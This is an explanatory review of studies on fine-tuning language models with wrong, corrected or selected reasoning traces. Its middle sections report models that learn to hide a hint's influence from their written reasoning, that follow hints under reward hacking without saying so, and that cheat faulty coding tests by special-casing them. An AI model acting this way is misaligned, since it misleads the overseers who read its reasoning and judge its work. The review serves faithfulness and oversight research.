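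Model-written traces with wrong answers beat correct human solutions on all three tasks where Chandra and colleagues had both. However, the traces and the human solutions also differed in writing style. To test the effect of style, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. On MATH, the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, the larger model's best result with any of the training sets.

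The last two columns are a better test of whether correctness matters, because the same model wrote both sets of traces. Training on traces with right answers gave better results on MATH, MBPP and especially Countdown, where a solution needs an exact sequence of operations, but slightly worse results on GSM8K. Chandra and colleagues report the highest test accuracy each model reached during training, which makes small differences less reliable.

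They also read a few traces by hand. Six of ten Gemma traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of ten with right answers had fundamental flaws. In one of those four, the model had to count the ways of choosing four courses that include English and at least one mathematics course. It counted some combinations twice and missed others, but still reached the right total of 9. Filtering by final answer would keep this trace and discard one that was sound except for a slip in the last line.

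To test how the amount of bad reasoning in the training data affects accuracy, they asked Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its traces that reached correct answers. After fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 23% on MATH with no flawed traces, 18% with a quarter flawed, 14% with half and 8% with all of them. The last score is below the 12% it had before any fine-tuning. Training on wrong reasoning can therefore lower accuracy, although the flawed traces also ended in wrong answers, which may account for part of the drop.

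### Reasoning about an unrelated task

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think to write about one task while answering another, using 5,000 examples for each of three tasks. For example, a question about the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate was followed by reasoning about calendar dates and then the right answer. They chose tasks on which a different model, Qwen3-4B, scored 15–18% without written reasoning and over 90% with it.

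They tested whether the content of a trace mattered by replacing it with other irrelevant reasoning:

score = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

Here p is the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, and p′ is the probability of the same answer after the replacement. For example, if the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the score would be 0.74, and if it didn't change, the score would be 0. During training, the scores dropped well below those of the original model.

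A low score on this test doesn't show that the model had learned to do the whole calculation internally. The model was prompted to reason about the unrelated task, so its own traces were already irrelevant, and the test mostly replaced one irrelevant text with another. The score shows only that it didn't matter which irrelevant text the model wrote. High accuracy would be better evidence, but Liu and colleagues say it was hard to maintain in this kind of training. They do give an example of a right answer after off-topic reasoning, so a model can produce both, at least when it is prompted to reason off topic.

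### Whether reinforcement learning removes taught errors

Developers often follow SFT with RL, which could undo the effect of bad traces. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tested this with the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K word problems. The researchers inserted one of six kinds of error into a correct trace and carried the error through the later steps. In one problem, the correct trace multiplies 12 by 3/2 to get 18 students, while the corrupted trace multiplies 12 by 3 and then by 2 to get 72.

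The 361 training sets, one of which had no errors, differed in the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. After SFT on one of these sets, each model was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that compares several attempts at the same question. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

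With SFT alone, average accuracy fell from 43.6% when no examples were corrupted to 13.8% when all were. After RL, it was about 60% at every level of corruption. Accuracy before RL barely predicted accuracy after it.

The effect of SFT also depended on which part of the example was wrong. Correct traces with wrong answers did the most damage, followed by wrong traces with wrong answers, then wrong traces with right answers. One would expect this order if the answer matters more than the steps. The results also suggest that some of the harm from Chandra and colleagues' flawed traces came from their wrong answers.

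Very little SFT was enough to prepare the model for RL. After SFT on eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the model scored 69.3% after RL, compared with 60.7% after SFT on the full set of correct traces and 35.0% with no SFT. The researchers conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of an answer and RL teaches the reasoning. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, but larger sets of correct sums did about as well as wrong ones, so this gap doesn't show that wrong arithmetic helps.

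The word "unlearns" is too strong, because the study scored only final answers. RL rewarded the model for right answers to the whole GSM8K training set, so it had plenty of information to replace a bad procedure. But the maze experiments suggest that its traces may not have become valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on swapped traces reached 98.5% accuracy without writing any valid traces.

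### Random errors and false beliefs

These experiments show that training on incorrect traces can help and that correct traces may add little. Correcting traces may still be worthwhile, because the errors in most of these experiments are inconsistent, unlike those a false belief would produce. A swapped trace has no stable relation to its question, and a corrupted sum in one example rarely agrees with the next, so the model can learn the format and ignore the rest. But if a hundred traces all contain the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that error is the most consistent thing about them, and a model could learn it as easily as it learns a format.

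The experiments also required little stored knowledge. The maze, the passage or the numbers were in the prompt, and working with them is a different task from correcting a fact that the model has to recall. Even the models that started with general knowledge had at most nine billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at ignoring a bad trace or learning from a good one.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a specific correction worked. Suppose 5 of 1,000 test questions depend on knowing Australia's capital, and the correction fixes the model's answers to all 5. The overall score would rise by only half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise in most of these experiments.

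The experiments do show that a gain after training on corrected traces could come from the format, the extra tokens or the writer's style rather than from the corrections. A researcher could check this by training one copy of a model on traces that give Canberra as Australia's capital, and another on the same traces with Melbourne in its place. The format, length and style would be nearly identical. If the two copies then named different capitals when asked to answer without a trace, the content of the training traces must have caused the difference.

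## Training on corrected or selected reasoning and measuring behaviour

The experiments on wrong traces mostly compared overall accuracy. Other researchers have edited or selected a model's traces, trained on them, and then measured a particular behavior, such as how often the model follows a misleading hint. Their experiments are the closest tests so far of what training on corrected traces does, although none corrects a false fact such as Sydney being the capital of Australia.

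If a model behaves differently after such training, the cause may be the traces in the training text or the answers that follow them, so it matters how each design handles both.

| Training | Change to the traces | Answers in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Reasoning written without a hint replaces reasoning written with one | The answers the model gave without the hint |
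| Verbalization fine-tuning | Added statements that the hint influenced the answer | The answers the hint produced |
| Training on honest code | Traces that dwell on passing faulty tests | Honest solutions only |
| Error injection | An inserted error, a remark that it is a mistake, and the right step | Correct answers |
| Selection for faithfulness | Only the traces that score best on a faithfulness test | Whatever the model answered |

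### Replacing reasoning that follows a hint

A hint can change a model's whole argument as well as its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo reasoned that oil spills reduce the supply of nutrients and chose option A. When the prompt favored option B, it reasoned that oil can break down and increase the supply. A person correcting the second argument might find no obviously wrong step.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, replaced such traces without checking them for errors.

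1. The model answers a question that contains no hint.
2. The researchers add a hint in favor of a randomly chosen option.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its response from step 1 to the question from step 2.

The method trains the model on the original reasoning, even if that reasoning was wrong, so the model learns to respond as it would have without the hint.

The training data included 10,000 examples, half with reasoning traces and half with direct answers, plus 10,000 general instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. In every example with a hint, the user suggested an answer. A control model was trained on its own responses to questions without hints.

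The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong option when a hint favored it, in percentage points. (For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer.)

| Hint | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
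| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Model's own earlier wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of all eight untrained hints | 43 | 38 | 27 |

After consistency training, the effect of the trained hint fell by 86% and the effect of untrained hints fell by 37% on average, on question sets that were not in the training data. But the average effect of untrained hints also fell in the control, from 43 to 38. Compared with the control, consistency training reduced the effect of untrained hints by about 29%.

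Training changed the answers the model chose as well as its wording, even with hints that looked nothing like a user's suggestion. On MMLU, the share of responses with coherent reasoning for a hinted wrong answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

However, training on the reasoning traces seems to have contributed little to this improvement. Chua and colleagues trained another model on direct answers alone and then tested it with written reasoning. Its average for hints not used in training was 29.9, compared with 26.6 for the model trained with traces. Training on direct answers alone therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement.

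*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares the method with one that uses no written responses at all. Activation consistency training adjusts the weights so that a prompt with a hint produces nearly the same activations as the prompt without it:

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with hint) − h₀(prompt without hint)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model being trained and h₀ those of the original model, at the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The training therefore acts before the model writes anything. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that the two methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's views, by similar amounts in this comparison. Training on text protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training.

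A model can evidently learn to resist hints without being trained on corrected reasoning, so if it resists them after that training, the corrections may not be the reason.

### Fewer mentions of the hint

Consistency training uses reasoning written without the hint, so it makes a model less likely to mention a hint, even when the hint still changes its answer. Chua and colleagues could not learn much about this side effect because GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely mentioned hints before training. When a user had suggested an answer, the share of checked responses that mentioned the suggestion fell from 4% to zero.

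Imran and colleagues tested for this with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They applied consistency training to both models, using prompts that contained an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with and without a hint. Among questions where adding the hint moved the answer to the hinted option, both models mentioned the hint much less often after training. This was also true on average for kinds of hint that were not in the training data. A control trained without hints mentioned them about as often as the original model.

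The mention rate could also have fallen without any concealment. These questions are so hard that the original models got only 13% and 11% of them right, so some answers will have switched to the hinted option by chance, with no influence to mention. If training removes the switches that the hint caused and leaves the chance ones, the mention rate falls. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the two kinds of switch.

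Their alternative training method helps here, because it rewards only answers. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the hint and 128 without. Each response to the hinted prompt receives the reward

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where p is the share of responses that choose the hinted option when the hint is present, p₀ is the share without it, and T is 1 if this response chooses the hinted option and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose p is 40% and p₀ is 5%. A response that follows the hint gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The content of the trace has no direct effect on the reward.

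For Llama, this method reduced the effect of untrained hints about as much as consistency training did, but mentions did not fall significantly. They should have fallen if chance switches explained the whole drop in mentions under consistency training. Some of that drop therefore seems to be real concealment, which the model learned from the wording of the training traces.

The results for GPT-OSS were more mixed. Consistency training did not make it more resistant to untrained hints on average, mainly because it became more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation. The alternative method reduced the model's mentions of the trained hint but increased its mentions of untrained hints on average.

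### Adding the hint to the trace

Researchers can also do the opposite, keeping the answer that the hint influenced and correcting the trace to acknowledge the hint. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call this verbalization fine-tuning in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 3,352 MMLU questions, most of them with one of two kinds of hint.

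When a hint changed the model's answer but the trace didn't acknowledge the hint, the researchers took the trace the model had written without the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then made small edits so that this trace acknowledged the hint and ended in the hinted answer. One question concerned a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba, and the original trace concluded that the law was unconstitutional. The edited version states that an earlier response favored option B and that this is affecting the analysis, then concludes that the law is constitutional.

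If the hint had not changed the answer, the researchers trained the model on its reasoning without the hint, as in consistency training.

They then used RL to strongly encourage the model to follow hints, rewarding the hinted wrong answer whenever a prompt contained a hint and the right answer otherwise. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. The table shows averages for five kinds of hint that appeared in RL but not in fine-tuning. The mention rates cover only responses that followed the hint.

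| Training before RL | Followed hint before RL | Mentioned it before RL | Followed hint after RL | Mentioned it after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | At least 99% | 11% |
| Consistency training | 2.5% | 4% | At least 99% | 1% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | Slightly over 10% | 43% | At least 99% | 94% |

Verbalization fine-tuning made the model acknowledge hints more often but did not reduce their influence on its answers. Consistency training reduced that influence without making the model more likely to acknowledge hints. The reduction disappeared once RL rewarded following hints, but the model still tended not to mention them. After RL, 99% of the consistency-trained model's responses followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for the model with no extra training and 6% for the model given verbalization fine-tuning.

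The RL reward ignored the trace, but a trace that acknowledges the hint and then follows it reliably leads to the rewarded answer. Once the model sometimes wrote such traces, RL could make them more common, which may explain the rise from 43% to 94%. Turpin and colleagues had predicted this increase, and it suggests that acknowledging the hint had become part of one way the model reached the answer. They didn't test whether the answer depended on the acknowledgment by deleting it from the traces.

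The sentences added to an edited trace are still invented. We know that the hint changed the answer, because the answer was different without it, but we don't know whether those sentences describe how the hint changed it. A model might also learn to attribute its answers to hints in general, including hints that had no effect.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built a faithfulness check into training. A second model reads the hinted prompt, the trace and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace until the prediction is right, up to ten times. Training then makes the rewritten trace more probable and the original less probable. Hase and Potts also mixed in many of the model's own responses to questions without hints, to keep those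 answers stable.

Their score combines two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model that attributed every answer to the hint in its traces would score 0, because it would misreport every answer the hint had not influenced. Training raised the score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B, so the added statements were mostly accurate. In a direct comparison, the method gained 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning gained 5. Hase and Potts did not try to make the models ignore hints, and they note that a trained model may still follow them.

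The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an option instead of for one. When the second model predicted answers to related questions without hints, training improved its accuracy by only 2 points, though the researchers had deliberately made those questions harder to predict by choosing ones where the two models disagreed. Still, the models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, and their traces became only slightly more informative in other ways.

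### Honest answers after reasoning about cheating

Training on reasoning traces can apparently push a model's behavior in the opposite direction from the answers that follow them. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks with test cases, one of which was wrong. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test gave the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing special code for the faulty case.

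The researchers first instructed the model to pass the tests even if this meant cheating, and it cheated in 28% of its responses. They discarded those responses and kept 146 honest solutions with their reasoning traces. Then they removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these solutions and traces.

On new tasks of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before, although it had trained only on honest solutions. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, the model cheated less than before.

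The traces offer a likely explanation. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% said the model intended to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number task, the model considered a workaround for the faulty test and then wrote correct code. Training made both correct code and thoughts about workarounds more probable. One reader of the results suggested that the effect on thoughts was larger because the model already wrote honest code most of the time, whereas thinking about the tests was new. If the model then acts on its reasoning, it will cheat more often.

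This would also explain the results when the researchers trained other models on the same responses. GPT-4o cheated more than before, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated less. Those two had cheated often to begin with, so they had more to learn from the honest solutions. All the models cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction left in.

The researchers ran the test on several models to rule out the possibility that hidden signals in the training text caused the result. A model can pick up a trait from text that another copy of the same model wrote, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. This usually works much less well between different models, so hidden signals are unlikely to explain the whole result. They may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

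Mislabeled data is also an unlikely cause. The researchers read many of the 146 responses and removed two or three cheating solutions that their automatic judge had missed. A multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge, showed the same effect.

The experiment lacked a control model trained on the same code without the traces. This control matters because the instruction to cheat may also have influenced the honest code in ways that are hard to see. Several readers asked for it, and one expected the effect to mostly vanish without the traces. Until someone runs it, the traces are the most plausible cause, but this is unproven.

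This result matters for trace correction because a typical filter on final answers would keep all 146 responses, each of which ended in an honest solution. Someone checking the steps might keep them too, since considering a workaround and rejecting it is not an error.

### Errors the model did not make itself

In the experiments so far, a model's behaviour either changed along with its reasoning traces or stayed much the same. Training can also teach a model to imitate the form of a correction without teaching it to correct errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles.

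In 80% of the training traces, every step was correct. The researchers inserted one to four errors into each of the others, and followed each error with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They left the wrong steps out of the training objective, so the model learned to respond to errors but not to make them. For each model trained this way, they trained a matching model on correct traces only.

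The error training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than five points. It raised accuracy on Sudoku by roughly ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but did not improve it for Gemma 3.

To find out why the gains were so small, Wu and colleagues cut traces off right after an error and let the model continue. Some errors came from the program that had made the training errors. Others came from the twin's attempts to solve problems, and these are a good stand-in for the model's own errors.

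| Model and task | Response | Inserted errors | Twin's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Noticed | 94% | 8% |

When a model noticed an error but failed to correct it, it often wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. (How often is unclear. Wu and colleagues call this almost universal in such cases, but also give a figure of 25% of all failed corrections for Qwen2.5 on multiplication. By the table's figures, errors it noticed but did not fix make up over 60% of those failures.)

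To check whether the inserted errors were realistic, the researchers took 100 traces in which a twin had made a multiplication error and generated 10,000 artificial errors for the same step. For each of the three models, the artificial errors included the twin's exact error in more than 95% of cases.

The better explanation is where the errors occur. The program inserts them at random, usually at steps the model would have got right. The wrong number conflicts with the one the model would have written, so the error is easy to detect, and the model can correct it by writing its own number. When the model makes an error itself, the wrong step is the one it gave the highest probability, so its first attempt at a correction will tend to repeat the error. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to check a step separately from learning to compute it, and never learn to use the check to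 change the computation. They did not look inside the models to test this.

The result applies to small models and artificial errors, and does not mean that correction always fails. An and colleagues had GPT-4 correct errors that models had actually made, and training on the corrections improved accuracy. But the small-model result shows that a model can learn to write "I made a mistake" in the right place without being able to fix the step, so counting self-corrections would make this training look much more successful than it was.

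### Choosing the most faithful traces

Developers can also sample several traces for each question and train on the best one, rather than edit them. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* introduces FaithMATE, a framework that selects traces by faithfulness. The researchers scored each trace with one test, then either fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring trace or used DPO to make it prefer that trace to the lowest-scoring one. They then measured whether the model also did better on tests they had not used for selection.

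Four of the tests alter the text of the trace, as Lanham and colleagues did. A fifth, Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test, erases reasoning steps from the model's weights. If training on traces selected with a text-based test also improves the unlearning score, it has probably changed more than the wording that scores well on the text-based test.

Training on traces selected with a text-based test raised the score on the unlearning test in 40 of 48 cases, which covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two sets of questions, four text-based tests and two training methods. The score is the share of a trace's steps whose erasure changes the direct answer, so it runs from 0 to 1. The gains were small, averaging between 0.0076 and 0.0399 depending on the test and the questions. For five-step traces, a gain of 0.04 means one more influential step in every five traces. Selecting traces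 with the unlearning test itself raised the score by only about 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.03 on the other.

These comparisons use the model before training as the baseline. Chua and colleagues' control showed that further training on its own responses can change a model, so some of the gain may be unrelated to faithfulness. The unlearning test also partly measures general damage, as Mitsuhashi and colleagues found when they erased irrelevant sentences, so a model would score higher on it if its answers became easier to disturb.

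Fine-tuning on the best traces improved faithfulness by an average of 0.013 across all the tests, compared with 0.020 for DPO. But on OpenbookQA, the school science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy more than DPO did (7.83% against 6.30%), so the gains in faithfulness and accuracy evidently had different sources. On LogiQA, average accuracy hardly changed with either method.

Training sometimes changed the reasoning without changing the answer. In one question, the model had to choose a good strategy for improving health, given the fact that rest is good for you. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly chose a spa trip but wrote that spas are often about appearance and might not improve health. After training, it chose the spa trip again and connected it to rest, which supports the answer better.

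### Which changes to a trace reach the answer

Together, these experiments suggest that a change to the trace affects the answer when the new text makes a different answer more likely, though none of them tested this. Reasoning written without a hint supports a different option from the hinted one, and thoughts about getting past a faulty test make cheating a more natural next step. But a sentence that acknowledges a hint fits the answer the model was already going to give, and "I made a mistake" doesn't indicate the right number.

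Replacing Sydney with Canberra in a trace meets this condition, so it should change the answers that follow. But that correction may also supply a fact the model doesn't have, and these experiments barely test that case. In every design except error injection, the model being trained had written most or all of the reasoning itself. The training text therefore contained few facts the model could not already produce, and the changes in behaviour probably came from how readily it used particular reasoning, not from new knowledge.

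## Comparing answers with and without written reasoning after training

If training corrects only the reasoning a model writes, the correction should stop helping when the model has to answer without writing any. Direct answers are therefore a useful test, especially since fine-tuning on chains of thought doesn't train the model to answer directly. Suppose a model trained on corrected chains of thought now writes in its reasoning that Australia's capital is Canberra. If it still says Sydney when it has to name the capital in one word, the training has probably changed little beyond the written reasoning. If it says Canberra, the new answer no longer depends on writing out the reasoning first.

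The test requires that the model write nothing but the answer, and that a model with the right knowledge could answer the question immediately. Many experiments that compare answers with and without reasoning fail at least one of these requirements.

### Facts that models can recall but not combine

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts in linked pairs. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to combine the two facts. Because the facts were invented, no model could have memorized the answer before this training.

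The researchers made 693 pairs and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them.

- For 450 pairs, the training data contained each fact separately, plus the combined question with two kinds of answer, one with the intermediate step written out and one direct.
- For the other 243 pairs, the training data contained only the separate facts. The researchers kept the combined questions for testing.

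After training, the models recalled the separate facts perfectly. They also did well on the new combined questions if they could write a step such as "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". When they had to answer directly, all four models scored at chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the probability given to the correct direct answers and found it was about the same as for answers shuffled between questions, so these models did not favor the right city.

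A formatting problem can't explain this. In the direct test, Llama and Qwen could choose only among valid answers, and all four models had been trained on direct answers to 450 such questions.

Balesni and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B again without the examples of written reasoning. The model recalled the separate facts as well as before but became much worse at combining them when it wrote out its reasoning. When it had to answer combined questions directly, it did no better than chance with or without those examples in training. So training on written reasoning helped the model use facts it had stored, but only when it could write out its reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn a fact from written reasoning alone, because the training data also stated every fact separately.

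Storing the two facts in different layers, in the order the model would need them, did not help. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name in its activations did not help either. The model learned to represent the name for the training pairs but not for new ones.

### When direct answers did combine two facts

The same study found three conditions in which models could combine facts without writing.

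One was training on documents that contained both facts together. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the held-back questions directly. Its accuracy fell when the researchers put facts about three other pairs between the two facts, and returned to chance with ten. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing because both names appeared in the same text, which would let it answer without using the link through Hay.

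Another was putting the facts in the prompt, mixed with those of ten other pairs, without fine-tuning, so the model didn't have to recall anything from its weights. Ren and colleagues saw a similar advantage when they put an edited fact in the prompt instead of the weights.

In the most informative condition, each question combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked for the creator or release year of her favorite language. The model had to recall the real fact from its earlier training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions without written reasoning. It would have scored about 64% if it had combined every pair of facts it knew.

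This result is well below perfect, but a shortcut could not have produced it, because no earlier text linked the invented people to these answers. Models can therefore combine facts without writing out their reasoning, so the failure with two invented facts needs a more specific explanation.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts. The training data included every fact separately, but only 95% of the facts also appeared in two-step questions.

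The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from that 95%, whether or not the first fact did. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

The researchers then examined what each of the eight layers contributed. By layer 5, the network had identified the entity that linked the two facts, so the remaining layers had to look up the second fact from the internal representation of that entity. But when the model learned the second fact in isolation, the lower layers retrieved the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output, so the upper layers had not been trained to look up that fact.

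Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by building a version of the network that runs the same four layers twice, so it can look up anything on the second pass that it can on the first. When both facts had appeared only by themselves, this model reached 84% on the artificial questions and 66% on natural-language questions. It learned from the same kind of data as the ordinary model, so missing facts did not cause the ordinary model's failure.

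This account also fits the results with invented people. Ordinary text probably gives a model a lot of practice at using the creator of Scala as the second step of an inference, whereas the invented birthplaces of invented spouses had appeared only on their own. Nobody has tested this connection, and the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied are tiny compared with Llama 3 8B.

Writing the intermediate step avoids the problem. Once "Hay" is in the text, the model can process the name from the first layer upward, as it did when it learned where Hay was born.

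### How traces change the course of learning

Training with traces can also change how quickly a model learns a task, and whether it learns the task at all. Pengmei and colleagues also compared models trained with and without traces on tasks other than chaining two facts. The test questions again combined facts that the models had seen only separately.

| Task | Trained with traces | Trained on answers only |
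|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three values | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities | 92% | 18% |
| Sort four entities | 83% | 4% |
| Chain two facts | 100% | 0% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

Traces barely helped with finding the highest value, which the model trained without them could do in a single step. They helped far more with sorting and chaining. On the last task, the model wrote the intermediate steps correctly 93% of the time but couldn't pick out the one entity that appeared in both of its lists. Training on correct steps is evidently not enough if the final step is too hard.

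To describe the speed of learning, they fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on the test questions:

accuracy(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k × (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

Here t is the number of training steps, L is the model's final accuracy, t₀ is the step at which it reaches half of L, and k is how steeply accuracy rises. With the largest training set, as sorting got harder, from three entities to five, t₀ rose from 55,000 steps to 118,000 and L fell from 0.91 to 0.80. The model with traces learned to chain two facts within 3,000 steps, while the model without them never did.

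Pengmei and colleagues compare traces to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by lowering the energy it needs. On this view, a trace splits one hard problem into easier ones. The curves fit the data reasonably well, but the claim that traces speed up learning exponentially comes largely from the analogy.

They also tracked how often the model got the answer right, and how often it got both the answer and the trace right. Both rates were near zero early in training. The first rate then rose before the second, so the model often gave a right answer after a wrong trace. The gap later closed, though it was larger and lasted longer on harder tasks. The researchers interpret this as a temporary phase in which the model relies on shortcuts.

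Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A model that picks one of three entities at random will be right a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. For sorting, the researchers also gave partial credit for answers but not for traces. Still, the pattern is a reason to test at several points in training, because a model that has just started to give correct answers may not yet be using its corrected traces.

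In the model trained on answers only, the answer became gradually easier for probes to read across the layers and was clearest near the last one. In the model with traces, probes could read the answer at every layer, because the model had already worked out most of it in the trace. This is another reason to probe for stored knowledge before the trace begins.

Each of these models learned only one format, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on traces improves a model's direct answers. Testing that requires a model trained on traces to answer without them.

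### Training with reasoning and answering without it

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, report large gains from doing this. (This is a different Wu from the one who inserted errors into traces.) They fine-tuned Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that can be switched on or off, on 100,000 mathematics problems with full traces, then tested them with thinking off. The table gives the eight-billion-parameter model's results and its average output length in tokens.

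| Questions | Thinking off, before training | Thinking off, after training | Thinking on, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.9% (245) | 93.0% (241) | 94.2% (2,020) |
| MATH-500 | 93.2% (1,096) | 96.6% (1,358) | 98.0% (4,894) |
| Olympiad problems | 65.5% (2,081) | 76.0% (3,134) | 81.4% (10,454) |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% (3,581) | 76.6% (7,961) | 80.0% (13,173) |

(AIME is a difficult American high-school competition. On all sets except GSM8K, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is right, which makes the scores look higher. For AIME there were 16 attempts.)

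The reasoning traces in the training data made a difference. When the researchers removed them and trained only on the text that followed, the model scored 91.2% on MATH-500, slightly worse than with no training. They conclude that the model had internalized the reasoning and could do it without writing it out.

The output lengths cast doubt on this for the difficult problems. A response of 7,961 tokens is too long to be a direct answer, and is more than twice the length of the model's responses before training. Words such as "wait" and "check" also became more common with thinking off, rising from 4.6 to 34.4 per AIME problem. When the researchers added examples without thinking to the training data, the responses to AIME problems shrank to 1,642 tokens and the score fell to 43.3%, below where it had started. Most of the gain on AIME therefore seems to have depended on writing more.

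The GSM8K result is better evidence of an internal change, because the score rose by three points while the responses stayed the same length. But at 241 tokens, the responses were long enough to include a worked solution to a grade-school problem, so the model may just have written better solutions.

An earlier method removed the reasoning more thoroughly. According to Balesni and colleagues, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained models on arithmetic problems with written steps, then gradually removed steps from the training examples until only a small fraction remained. The models learned to do most of the calculation without writing it out. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to do internally a computation it previously wrote out.

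Training that gradually removes the steps is weaker evidence about corrected traces, because its objective comes closer to rewarding a direct answer as the steps disappear, which ordinary trace fine-tuning never does. Balesni and colleagues also point out that a network can do parts of an arithmetic problem in parallel, but it can't look up Hay's birthplace before it has identified Hay.

### Reasoning that moves into the visible answer

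Switching thinking off usually means giving the model an empty thinking section, but the model can still reason in the visible answer that follows. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a judge model found reasoning in 92–100% of the responses that Qwen3 models gave with thinking off.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own models to see where this comes from. A model trained only on short solutions scored 53.1% on MATH-500, and its responses averaged 430 tokens. A model trained on a mixture of short solutions and long traces scored 77.4% with thinking off, but its responses averaged 2,971 tokens. They contained a total of 64,622 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the first model's responses contained none. Training on traces improved the answers given with thinking off, but it also added a lot of written reasoning to them.

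Not all of this extra text was useful. The researchers cut the average response on MATH-500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens without losing accuracy, partly by using different questions for the two kinds of training example. Longer output therefore suggests that reasoning may have moved into the response, but it doesn't prove that the added text produced the gain.

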